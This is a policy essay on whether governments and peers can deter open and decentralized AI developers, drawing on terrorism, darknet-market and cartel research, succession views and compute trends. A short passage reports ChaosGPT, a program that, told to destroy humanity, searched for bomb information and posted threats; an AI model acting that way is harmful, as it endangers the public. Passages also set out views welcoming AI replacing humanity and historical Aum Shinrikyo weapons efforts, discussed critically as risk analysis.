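The most damaging critics of al-Qaida were men whom Western governments would not have chosen. Abu Muhammad al-Maqdisi had been Zarqawi's teacher. The Saudi preacher Salman al-Odah, who asked bin Laden on television how many innocent people had died in al-Qaida's name, had supported attacks on American troops in Iraq. A government can hardly endorse such people, and may have to tolerate opinions it detests to benefit from their criticism.

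### What open AI developers could lose

This section compares open developers with militant groups only because both depend on other people's good opinion, and the developers in some ways depend on it more. What they do is not comparable to terrorism. A volunteer project pays no salaries, so it attracts people partly through the respect they earn by taking part. Its leading engineers publish under their own names and will want jobs, grants or investors afterward.

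Disapproval would affect the people who are hardest to replace. It would have less effect on someone who rents out chips for tokens under an account number, because nobody knows who they are. It would have no effect on the few developers who reject human survival as a goal and welcome being condemned for it.

The rewards currently mostly favor publication. Releasing an impressive open model brings invitations, job offers and thousands of grateful users. Delegitimization would require other developers to see some releases as disgraceful while still admiring the rest.

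### Restraint that has already happened

Open developers have sometimes limited their models without any law requiring it. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. They published the weights, code and training data, but had trained the model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include plants, animals and people. As a result, the model performed poorly on those viruses.

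James Black and colleagues later tested how well this precaution lasted. They trained the smaller version of Evo 2 further on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans, and it recovered some of the missing ability. So the exclusion makes misuse harder but does not prevent it. It is still valuable as evidence of a norm, because the developers gave up some scientific usefulness and said so publicly.

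In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer collective committed to open models, did something similar for text with the British government's AI Security Institute. They filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data of several models and found that this made the models much harder to retrain for harmful purposes. The published work matters for delegitimization because other open developers regard the EleutherAI researchers as peers.

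The best-documented case of an individual changing his mind began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a copy of the same size and announced that he would publish it. After conversations with people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to and explained why in an essay. He thought publishing the copy would teach laboratories that caution was pointless because somebody would always release what they withheld, although he did not think the copy itself was dangerous.

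Leahy was able to publish his copy and had said that he would, so his decision not to is unusually good evidence that a norm changed behavior. But nobody had threatened him, and he came to agree with the norm, so this was persuasion rather than deterrence. His decision also made little difference to what the public could download. Two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy that August, arguing that many others could do the same and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text. OpenAI released the original in November.

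Open condemnation has a weaker record. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a large YouTube audience, trained a model on posts from a notoriously racist message board, let it post there without disclosing that it was a bot, and published the weights. Hugging Face blocked downloads, and more than 300 researchers signed a statement condemning him. He was unrepentant. Within a year he was helping to lead Open Assistant, an open chatbot project for which more than 13,000 volunteers wrote and rated conversations. The signatories were mostly academics, and the volunteers evidently disagreed with them or did not care.

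The *Statement on Superintelligence* is the broadest attempt to set a norm. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published it in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI scientists, and more than 100,000 people have signed since.

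The statement does not distinguish between open and closed projects, so open developers cannot fairly regard it as an attack on them. It also does not criticize developers who stop short of superintelligence. Its weakness is that it does not specify where superintelligence begins, so a volunteer team that built a model stronger than the previous one could sincerely believe that the statement did not apply to them.

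The public seems to agree with the signatories. The institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn, and 64 percent thought that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. Only 5 percent favored fast development without regulation. The institute had an interest in the result, but the margin is wide enough that some slanting of the questions would not reverse it.

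That majority could support a law, but it would not necessarily deter an open developer. Jordanian opinion hurt al-Qaida because it claimed to defend Jordanians and hoped to recruit them. A volunteer project recruits other developers, whose views differ. In a 2026 survey of about 1,400 developers for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones.

### The moral case for open development

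Many of these developers think that publishing models is a duty. They mainly argue that a few companies or governments will abuse a technology this powerful if they control it, and that anyone who can download a model has some protection against them. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compares the present with the 1990s, when one company tried to control access to the web and an open community stopped it.

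Krikorian gives modest examples. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for Māori, a market too small to interest large companies, under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs offline on their phones. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released all of it. None of them needed a company's permission, and no company can cut off their access.

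Another argument for open models is that they improve safety, because outside researchers can examine them for flaws and defenders can run them when a company's own model refuses to help. Concentrated power is also a real danger, and many people who fear advanced AI worry about it too. These arguments are strong for most models now in use, but they are weakest for a model that could help a small group kill a great many people, because wide distribution protects nobody from a weapon that favors the attacker.

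Open developers' argument is about power, so condemnation from governments and large companies tends to confirm it. When a government calls these developers irresponsible, they suspect it wants control, and a company that sells access to closed models has an obvious commercial motive for criticizing them. In 2026, start-ups and large companies united against proposed restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and pressure on the hubs that host models could provoke similar opposition.

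Broad condemnation would also fall on people unconnected to the danger. Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, who interviewed 36 people for the Decentralization Research Center, conclude that most alternatives to the big companies do not need to match the most advanced models and fall outside the safety debate about those models. If critics condemned the cassava model and a possible weapon alike, their developers would have a reason to defend each other.

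Critics would do better to accept the moral case for open models and argue from it. Someone who opposes concentrated power has reason to worry about a model that lets a handful of people threaten everyone else, much as someone who believed in defending Muslims had reason to object to the Amman bombings. The argument would be most convincing coming from developers who have published important open models and still defend most releases.

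### Evidence that a norm changed behavior

A developer who leaves out dangerous data may be following a norm, avoiding legal trouble or saving money. Stronger evidence of a norm's effect would come from people who wanted to publish, could have done so, and gave something up by not publishing. Their messages from the time would show whether they feared their colleagues' disapproval or had come to think the release was wrong. Either motive would reduce the danger, but only fear of disapproval would count as deterrence.

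Researchers could also compare a field that has a norm with one that doesn't. Suppose 5 of 20 new open biology models exclude dangerous viruses in the year before scientists agree on a norm, and 14 of 20 do so in the year after. If similar precautions rise from 5 to 11 of 20 models in a field without such an agreement, the norm accounts for at most 3 of the 9 additional biology models, and something common to both fields explains the rest. With numbers this small, even those 3 could be due to chance.

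Comparing anonymous and named releases is another way to test why developers take a precaution. People who publish under a false name do not risk their reputations, so if they ignore a precaution that named developers nearly always take, the named developers are probably acting partly from fear of disapproval. If both groups take it equally often, they have probably accepted the reasons for it and are more likely to keep taking it when nobody is watching.

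Most of this evidence does not exist yet, because there is usually no public record of an unreleased model. Leahy's decision is public only because he announced his plans and then explained why he had dropped them. Model hubs and conferences could ask developers to record what they withheld and why, as the Evo 2 team did, so that researchers could count such cases.

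## When crackdowns spread the activity

Displacement is the movement of an activity to other places, methods or people after a crackdown. A drug dealer whom police chase off a corner may move to the next street or take orders by phone, and if police jail him, a rival may serve his customers. AI developers who fear their colleagues' disapproval may hold a model back, but they may also publish it under a false name, which would be displacement too.

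The hydra effect is displacement in which a crackdown leaves more of the activity, or more actors, than there were before. The name comes from the monster in Greek myth that grew two heads for each one Hercules cut off.

Crackdowns can also reduce crime that the police did not target, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd argue that this happens because offenders are unsure how far the added risk extends and overestimate how much less rewarding the crime has become. A burglar who hears that police are watching one estate may avoid the whole district.

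### The share that moves and the harm it does

Suppose 100 people do something harmful in the open, each causing one unit of harm, and a crackdown stops 80 of them. A share *m* of the 80 carry on somewhere harder to see, where each does *k* times as much harm because nobody can warn the victims or step in. Total harm is then

20 + 80 × *m* × *k*

| Share that moves | Same harm each | Twice the harm | Four times the harm |
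|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 36 | 52 |
| 30% | 44 | 68 | 116 |
| 60% | 68 | 116 | 212 |

Harm was 100 before the crackdown, so the crackdown increases harm whenever *m* × *k* is greater than 1, whether the police stopped 80 people or 20. Police who counted only what they could see would report an 80 percent reduction in every cell of the table, including the three where harm increased.

### Metal detectors and other attacks

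The classic evidence of displacement among terrorists comes from the airport metal detectors introduced in 1973, which reduced hijackings but increased other attacks. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) reports this result, using quarterly records of international terrorism and a statistical method that allows each type of attack to affect the others. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) puts the changes at 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents away from planes, and 7 more assassinations.

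Cynthia Lum and colleagues pooled five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programs, they found about 6 fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, with no significant effect on the total.

Terrorists probably switched tactics less than these figures suggest. Sandler puts hijackings before 1973 at more than 16 per quarter worldwide, or over 320 between 1968 and 1972. Dugan and colleagues classed only 123 hijackings as terrorist in the whole period from 1947 to 1985. Most of the hijackings that the detectors prevented must therefore have been by people who wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba, who are unlikely to have taken up assassination instead. Terrorists may have had other reasons to kill and kidnap more people in the 1970s.

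The American embassy case is more convincing because the attackers' target stayed the same. After the United States fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and soldiers outside the walls increased. Sandler concludes that cutting terrorists' resources works better than protecting one kind of target, because it should reduce every kind of attack.

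### Ordinary crime

Displacement is less common in ordinary crime than people expect. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or less rewarding. The evaluations contained 574 observations of other crime, which rose in 26 percent of them and fell in 27 percent. Where displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

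Many offenders give up when a crime is blocked. In interviews from the 1980s, only 43 percent of burglars said they would look for another target if something stopped them from committing a burglary. Moving to a new area also takes effort, because burglars know their own neighborhoods best.

These results are less reassuring for online activity, where switching to an unfamiliar website involves no physical distance. Most of the evaluations looked for crime that had moved a short distance within a short time, and researchers know much less about changes of method.

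### Operations Onymous and Bayonet

Darknet markets are a better test because their customer reviews are public, which lets researchers estimate sales before and after a police operation. On these websites, anonymous sellers, mostly of drugs, take payment in cryptocurrency and build a reputation through the reviews.

In November 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries seized Silk Road 2 and two other large markets in Operation Onymous. Two rivals, Agora and Evolution, stayed open. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) compared the 41 weeks up to the operation with the 21 weeks after it. Sales fell for about nine weeks, even on the two markets the police had not touched, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Sales then rose quickly to about twice their earlier level. Prices never rose, so the remaining sellers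 do not seem to have charged more for the added risk.

Researchers disagree about how many sellers moved to other markets. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that only 8 percent of sellers who had traded exclusively on the seized markets reappeared on Agora or Evolution within 12 weeks under a traceable name. Ladegaard, in *Crime displacement in digital drug markets*, counted 672 sellers on Silk Road 2 shortly before its closure and found 357 of them still trading on Agora and 298 on Evolution, so at least 53 percent stayed in business.

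Ladegaard suggests that the two studies covered different markets and that the earlier one used patchier data. Much of the gap between their findings probably comes from whom they counted. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that among sellers who already had shops on both a seized market and a surviving one, 89 percent were still selling 12 weeks later. Ladegaard's count includes such sellers, many of whom lost one shop but kept another and did not move to a new market.

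The number of darknet markets fell from 19 to 12 after Operation Onymous, then rose to 22 by the following May and 25 in March 2016. The trade was growing fast before the operation, and there might have been as many markets without it, so the rise isn't clear evidence of a hydra effect.

Operation Bayonet, in July 2017, had a longer effect. The FBI took down AlphaBay, the largest darknet market, without announcing it. Many of its users moved to Hansa, which Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days and collected customers' addresses. The number of markets fell from 26 to 17 and had not recovered eleven months later.

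van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, traced the 220 sellers who joined the next leading market, Dream Market, that July and August. By their counts, about half had come from AlphaBay, only 2 percent from Hansa alone, and about 40 percent had no traceable past. Some of that 40 percent were probably beginners. Others seem to have thrown away reputations that had taken them months or years to build, which a seller would hardly do unless he thought the police might know who he was.

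Distrust can shrink these markets without police action. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* covers 39 markets from 2013 to 2015. It reports that the number of sellers fell by 627 after Operation Onymous and by 910 after the closure of Evolution, whose operators had disappeared with their customers' money. Evolution was the largest market at the time, however, so its closure would have led to the loss of more sellers than most closures.

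Ladegaard also measured displacement from one seller to another. In December 2014 Dutch police arrested HollandOnline, who was selling about $11,800 worth of MDMA a week on Agora. They kept the arrest secret for about three months, so it could not have frightened other sellers. The other established Dutch sellers together gained about $7,000 a week, or 59 percent of his former sales, so *m* in the formula above was about 0.6.

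### Mexican cartels

Removing the head of a drug cartel can increase *k* as well, because people fight with guns to replace him. Mexico began a military campaign against its cartels in December 2006 and captured or killed many of their leaders. By 2011, the number of major trafficking organizations had grown from about six to about sixteen.

*The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) compared places where the government had removed a gang leader with similar places where it had not. Killings connected with the drug trade rose, mostly in the first six months. Killings among the rest of the population rose for longer, perhaps because the remaining gangs turned to robbery and extortion once nobody controlled them. Jason Lindo and María Padilla-Romo estimated that capturing a leader raised the municipality's murder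 rate by about 80 percent for at least a year.

The Mexican government may have targeted cartel leaders in places where violence was about to rise anyway. Melissa Dell's *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015) avoids this problem by using very close mayoral elections, in which the winner is almost a matter of chance. Drug-related violence rose sharply after narrow victories by the party leading the crackdown, and traffic shifted to other routes. The crackdown therefore probably caused some of the violence, but this does not show how much a longer campaign would have achieved.

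### From Napster to networks without a center

Napster, which started in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers, but the company's servers kept the list of who had which songs. Record companies sued, a court ordered Napster to block their songs, and the service shut down in July 2001.

Napster's users already had alternatives when a court order led to its shutdown. Gnutella, released in 2000, passed each search from one user's computer to the next, so there was no central list for a court to shut down. Kazaa, which used some of its users' computers to index files, soon had millions of people sharing files at once.

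Record companies began suing individual file sharers in 2003. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29 percent that spring to 14 percent by the end of the year. *Is P2P dying or just hiding?* (2004) measured internet traffic directly and found no such decline. More of the traffic was disguised, and some users had presumably stopped admitting that they downloaded music. Similarly, Décary-Hétu found that large police operations against online piracy groups had no significant effect on the number of active groups or the number of files they released.

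### When displacement is strong

Displacement tends to be strong when newcomers need little skill or money and customers keep buying. It is weaker when the activity depends on scarce supplies, large scale or trust among participants. The A.Q. Khan network, which sold nuclear technology, is the clearest example of weak displacement. Displacement is much stronger among ransomware gangs, which re-form under new names after takedowns.

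| Activity | Cost of entry | What is hard to replace | What followed a crackdown, or probably would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing music | Almost nothing | Nothing | A move to networks with no center |
| Selling drugs online | Low | A reputation | Recovery within months, slower after infiltration |
| Smuggling drugs in Mexico | Moderate | Control of routes | More groups and more violence |
| Selling nuclear technology | Very high | Designs, suppliers, contacts | No full successor |
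| Adapting an open-weight AI model | Low | Little, once the weights are public | A move to other hosts and false names |
| Training a large model with volunteers | High | Chips, a coordinator, contributors' trust | Delay, and perhaps a smaller successor |

Decentralized AI developers who adapt and share published models are like people who share music, and a ban would push much of their activity out of sight. Training a large model from scratch is closer to A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling business, because it needs many contributors at once, and they can hardly be recruited in secret. A crackdown on training would probably have to catch fewer people to do lasting damage than a crackdown on sharing.

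### Would limits on large laboratories feed decentralized projects?

Some opponents of strict limits on the largest AI companies argue that the work would move to open or decentralized projects, which nobody can supervise. Investors in decentralized AI welcome that prospect. Jake Brukhman, whose company CoinFund invests in the field, writes in Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) that a data center can be "outspent, sanctioned, or seized" but a worldwide network of small computers cannot. He concedes that decentralized training is behind the frontier for now.

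The argument is right that *k* could be large, since a volunteer project may have no safety team and cannot withdraw a published model, but it is weaker on *m*.

Suppose a limit stops a company from using 100,000 chips for a 90-day training run. Volunteers respond by gathering 2,000 similar chips, more than ten times as many as Covenant-72B used at once. Slow connections reduce their efficiency to 40 percent, leaving the equivalent of 800 chips, so the same run would take about 31 years. Only 0.8 percent of the computing has moved to the volunteers, and each unit of it would have to be more than 125 times as dangerous as the company's for the limit to backfire.

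Know-how moves more easily than computing power. If a few of the company's engineers left and published a method that cut the computing needed for training tenfold, the volunteers would need about three years. They could also avoid most of the computing by starting from an existing open-weight model. The figure of 125 is also misleading if danger appears suddenly at some level of ability, because a slow project that eventually reached that level would still be dangerous.

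A limit on the large AI companies could also slow open projects, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Many of these projects adopt the companies' published methods or train on their models' answers, so they would have less to copy if the companies stopped advancing.

Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to keep their lead because they can quickly adopt any technique that helps decentralized projects. That reasoning fails under a strict limit, because the companies could not use the technique to stay ahead of the volunteers. A limit that bound only large companies would eventually let others overtake them. A limit on all training runs above a certain size, whoever owned the chips, would not, as long as developers could not evade it by splitting a run into pieces.

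Most of the displaced work would probably not go to decentralized projects. A company that could not train a larger model at home would sooner build abroad, or try to get more out of the computing it was allowed, than hand its work to volunteers. Demand for decentralized models would rise more if the companies that now release their weights stopped doing so. Kryś and colleagues also think decentralized training would matter most in that situation. Brukhman reports that Alibaba, one of the main Chinese suppliers of open models, has released three closed models in a row.

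Governments can influence where displaced activity goes. While Dutch police were running Hansa, they banned fentanyl sales but allowed sales of other drugs, because those would have happened on another market anyway. Ladegaard suggests that police announce they will first pursue the markets selling the most dangerous goods, to give sellers a reason to choose the others. A government that limited the largest training runs could likewise leave smaller open projects alone, and even lend them computing time. Engineers who wanted to build models in the open would then have a legal way to do it, which should reduce the share who go underground. It would not attract people whose whole purpose was to exceed the limit.

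## Developers who welcome catastrophe or human replacement

Some people might break a limit on AI because they want the outcome it is meant to prevent. Most warnings about advanced AI are written on the assumption that nobody wants humanity to lose control of it or die out, so they cannot deter someone who does.

Suppose a developer values publishing a powerful model at 50 and thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that it will kill everyone. If he rates human extinction at −100,000, the risk lowers the expected value of publishing by 100 and he holds back. If he does not care whether humanity survives, the risk does not affect his decision and he publishes. If he rates extinction at +100,000, the risk raises the expected value of publishing by 100, and stronger evidence of danger makes him more eager to publish.

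To deter a developer who welcomes catastrophe, a government has to threaten something else that he values. Even someone who wants everyone dead may prefer freedom to prison, and the government would also rather leave him free and harmless than have to hunt him down. If so, their preferences are not precisely opposed. Trager and Zagorcheva rule out the case of precisely opposed preferences, in which the two sides would, in the strategist Thomas Schelling's words, "just proceed to hurt and frustrate each other".

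That overlap is enough for a threat to deter him when he is unlikely to succeed. If he values extinction 1,000 times as much as his freedom and has one chance in 10,000 of causing it, his expected gain is worth a tenth of his freedom. A 20 percent chance of life in prison is a larger expected loss, so it can deter him. If he values extinction a million times as much, the same odds give an expected gain worth 100 times his freedom, and no prison sentence can deter him.

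### Speed, succession and extinction

Critics often confuse people who want fast AI progress with people who accept that AI may replace humanity, people who want to build a worthy successor, or people who want humanity to end.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). He means that intelligence need not stay in living bodies. But people can want fast AI development without sharing that view. The investor Marc Andreessen lists e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but his manifesto says that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology".

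Others expect AI to take over and see no reason to fight it. The roboticist Hans Moravec said future machines alarmed him less than they alarmed many people because he considered them our "mind children". Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called efforts to protect humanity from AI "speciesist". Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, said in 2023 that "we should not resist succession", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024).

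Sutton gave four reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no single body speaks for humanity or could stop the technology, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will then gain resources and power. Patel accepted all four points but replied that they do not make the outcome good. He said that Nazis were human too, and nobody would happily hand the future to them. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, and that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

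Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks the goal of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it "determine the future path of life itself", according to a Wired report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. He compares consciousness to a flame that humanity carries and that AI might carry further. By that standard, an AI that killed everyone and wasn't conscious would be a disaster. Faggella discussed which kinds of succession to avoid in a 2026 interview with the journalist Robert Wright. He favors the right amount of AI regulation, according to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*.

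These opinions are lawful, and none of these men publicly calls for violence. Even wanting human extinction is not a crime. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) mentions the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which dates from 1991. Its supporters propose that people stop having children, which harms nobody.

Critch and Tsimerman put people willing to kill everyone in their own category and imagine a future in which people compete to simulate atrocities until some of them want to commit real ones. This imagined scenario is not evidence. The nearest real event, in April 2023, was probably a stunt. An anonymous user told ChaosGPT, a program built on a commercial model, to destroy humanity. It searched the web for information on powerful bombs and posted threats on Twitter.

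### What Aum Shinrikyo wanted and feared

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is the best-known group to have tried to cause a catastrophe. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that a world war was coming and that his followers would survive it and build a new society. The sect began trying to make biological weapons in 1990 and later turned to chemical ones. On March 20, 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016).

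Asahara wanted a disaster, but he did not want to die or to see humanity end. When police found him that May, he was hiding in a compartment in one of the sect's buildings with a large sum of cash. He also had an organization to lose, and police could search the compounds that held its laboratories. The sect's legal status as a religion gave it tax advantages and made the authorities reluctant to investigate it.

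Within three months, fear of the police led the sect first to destroy sarin and then to use it. On January 1, 1995, a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near its main compound. Aum expected a search and destroyed most of its stock. In March its leaders learned that a large raid was imminent, and Asahara approved the subway attack, hoping to divert the police. The raid came two days after the attack. The sect's chemists had made the new sarin in a hurry, and its impurity probably saved many lives.

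In January the leaders could still hope to escape punishment by getting rid of the evidence. By March they expected the raid whether they attacked or not, so the threat gave them little reason to hold back. But leaving Aum alone had not restrained it either. In June 1994, when the police were paying it little attention, members released sarin in Matsumoto near the homes of judges hearing a case against the sect, and eight people eventually died.

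For CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a team led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig interviewed members of the sect, some on death row, to find out why its weapons fell short. The sect had money and trained scientists, but its biological weapons caused no known deaths, and the anthrax it sprayed in Tokyo was a harmless vaccine strain. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig argues that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" that comes only from laboratory practice, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

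Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that these failures did not discourage the leaders. They kept trying for years and then relied on the weapon that worked better. The prospect of failure seems to have led them to change their method while keeping the same aim.

### Sacred values

Psychologists call values that people refuse to trade for money or safety "sacred values". Such values can make a threat counterproductive. In *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented Israelis and Palestinians with hypothetical peace deals that required them to compromise on something sacred. Some versions added a material benefit, and others a symbolic sacrifice by the other side. Among people who held the issue sacred, the material benefit increased support for violent opposition to the deal, while the symbolic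 sacrifice reduced it.

Threats, like bribes, can backfire when people hold a value sacred. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, surveyed people in Iran and found that a small share treated nuclear energy as sacred. Both rewards and punishments made this group angrier and more opposed to a deal. The program was a fairly recent national cause, so a value does not need centuries to become sacred. Some developers already regard publishing AI models as a duty, and a few might come to treat it as sacred.

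The anthropologist Scott Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, argues that harsher consequences for violence are unlikely to dissuade "devoted actors", people whose identity has merged with a group and its sacred values. Other researchers call these values "pseudo-sacred" because people in experiments do compromise on them, for example to save many lives. Atran replies that those experiments mostly asked American students what they would do, while his team studied fighters who had made sacrifices.

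The critics' results may be the better guide to most AI developers, whose lives are more like a student's than a frontline fighter's. The deal experiments also measured what people said about hypothetical offers. People may still obey a government whose threats have made them angrier.

Atran's argument also applies more to personal losses than to the odds of success. Someone who isn't deterred by prison may still avoid a project that will probably fail, much as al-Qaida's leaders turned down complicated attacks.

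Peers may have some influence too. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* (Hamid and colleagues, 2019) reports brain scans of supporters of a radical Islamist group in Barcelona. Regions associated with weighing costs were less active when participants said how far they would go for a sacred value. Part of one of those regions was active when they saw that their peers disagreed, at least in participants who were sensitive to peer influence. Brain activity is weak evidence of what someone will do, but this result suggests that disagreement from inside the group may work where a government's threat does not.

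### What could still restrain them

Most accelerationists and people who accept succession have companies, jobs and investors. If a government banned some kinds of training, ordinary penalties should deter them about as well as they deter other developers, whatever they think about the distant future. Sutton believes succession is inevitable, which gives him little reason to take legal risks to bring it about. He does oppose central control, and his *The future of AI*, the summary of a 2026 talk, recommends "decentralized cooperation" instead of control "based on fear/safety".

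People who want AI to be a worthy successor to humanity care what that successor is like, which gives others something to bargain with. They have their own reasons to oppose a rushed project with no testing, since it is unlikely to produce a wise and conscious AI. A government could also fund research on machine consciousness, which would show respect for their concerns and might work better than offering them money.

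Colleagues may have a good deal of influence over developers who welcome human replacement. Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, suggests that the idea of a noble succession appeals to AI builders because they know their work is risky and want to see themselves as good. If Kulveit is right, these builders want approval, which their colleagues could withdraw. A commenter objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyze opponents before answering their arguments, and that a similar essay could explain away concern about AI safety. Kulveit also points out that most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would probably require force or trickery, which conflicts with Sutton's own wish that change be voluntary.

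A wish to be remembered can restrain someone only if he thinks people must survive to remember him. An AI company researcher told a Vox reporter that he would accept human extinction because AI had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on. He could still object to an AI that made no use of that writing.

Someone who wants to kill everyone cares little about approval, but he may need helpers who do not share his aim. Most of Aum's thousands of followers knew nothing about its weapons. The chip owners and engineers behind a large training run could likewise respond to threats and rewards that would not move him. He avoids this weakness if he can do everything alone with a published model.

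Delaying human replacement ought to appeal even to people who accept it. *Unpicking Extinction*, an essay on e/acc and the ethics of extinction, argues that people who are untroubled by extinction should still want to postpone it, because it is irreversible and waiting keeps other options open. This argument will not persuade an accelerationist who thinks speed is good in itself. Delay does not satisfy someone who wants everyone dead either, though it gives them time to change their mind.

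### Telling opinions from plans

Deterrence suits accelerationists, people who accept AI replacing humans, and people who believe in a worthy successor to humanity, if they break any law. Stopping someone determined to kill everyone takes prevention, which means arresting them for their preparations and keeping dangerous materials out of their reach. Aum Shinrikyo's history suggests that police should search all of a group's sites simultaneously and without warning.

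Prevention has to focus on conduct, because watching people for their opinions, such as everyone who attends a talk on succession, would produce many false suspects. It could also do harm, since *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, a study of radicalization, cites evidence that social exclusion makes people who identify strongly with a group more extreme in its defense.

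Nobody has good figures on how many people hold these views. Vox says that succession is "not a fringe view" and that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium in New York in September 2025. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, called it "a niche position" with influential believers. Both descriptions could be right, since a small group can matter if its members work at leading laboratories. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximize total wellbeing, might risk extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. But a utilitarian also has a strong reason to avoid killing everyone for machines that may feel nothing.

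People who want to kill everyone appear to be far rarer. Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread biological weapons as an aerosol or to use anthrax: Aum's and the letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Neither aimed to cause human extinction. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recounts how, after Aum's attack, several public figures wrongly predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years.

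The small number of attempts to kill everyone does not prove that few people want to, because the difficulty may have deterred others. If one person in a million wanted to, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. If one in 1,000 of them could help train a large model, only eight could take part, and they would have to find one another without alerting anyone. If misusing a published model took skills that one person in ten has, 800 of the 8,000 could try it alone.

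## Whether diffuse developers can reach dangerous capability

How much harm any of these people could do depends on how capable a model they can get. On one view, diffuse developers will never have a model capable enough to matter, so governments do not need to deter them. That view rests on three claims:

1. The most capable models take resources on the scale of a state's budget.
2. Only the most capable models are dangerous.
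3. Diffuse actors cannot gather such resources.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, notes that many proposals for regulating AI rely on the assumption that decentralized training will stay far behind centralized training, because scattered computers are harder to monitor.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that a 10-gigawatt network of data centers would cost about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers. The network could support a training run 100 times the size of the one behind xAI's Grok 4, the largest at the time. More of the money comes from companies than from governments. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

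### How fast decentralized training could catch up

The best-supported claim is that diffuse actors cannot gather such resources. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. But the compute used in decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the largest models.

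If both trends continue, the gap shrinks 4-fold each year. The time it takes to close is

*t* = log *G* / log *r*

where *G* is the size of the gap and *r* is the factor by which it shrinks each year. With *G* = 1,000 and *r* = 4, that is five years. Epoch AI gives five and a half, which fits a gap of about 2,000. Either way, decentralized training would catch up around the end of 2030 or in 2031.

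This arithmetic doesn't show how much hardware the volunteers would need. If the largest runs keep growing 5-fold a year, they will be about 3,000 times bigger in five years, and decentralized runs would have to grow more than 3 million-fold to match them.

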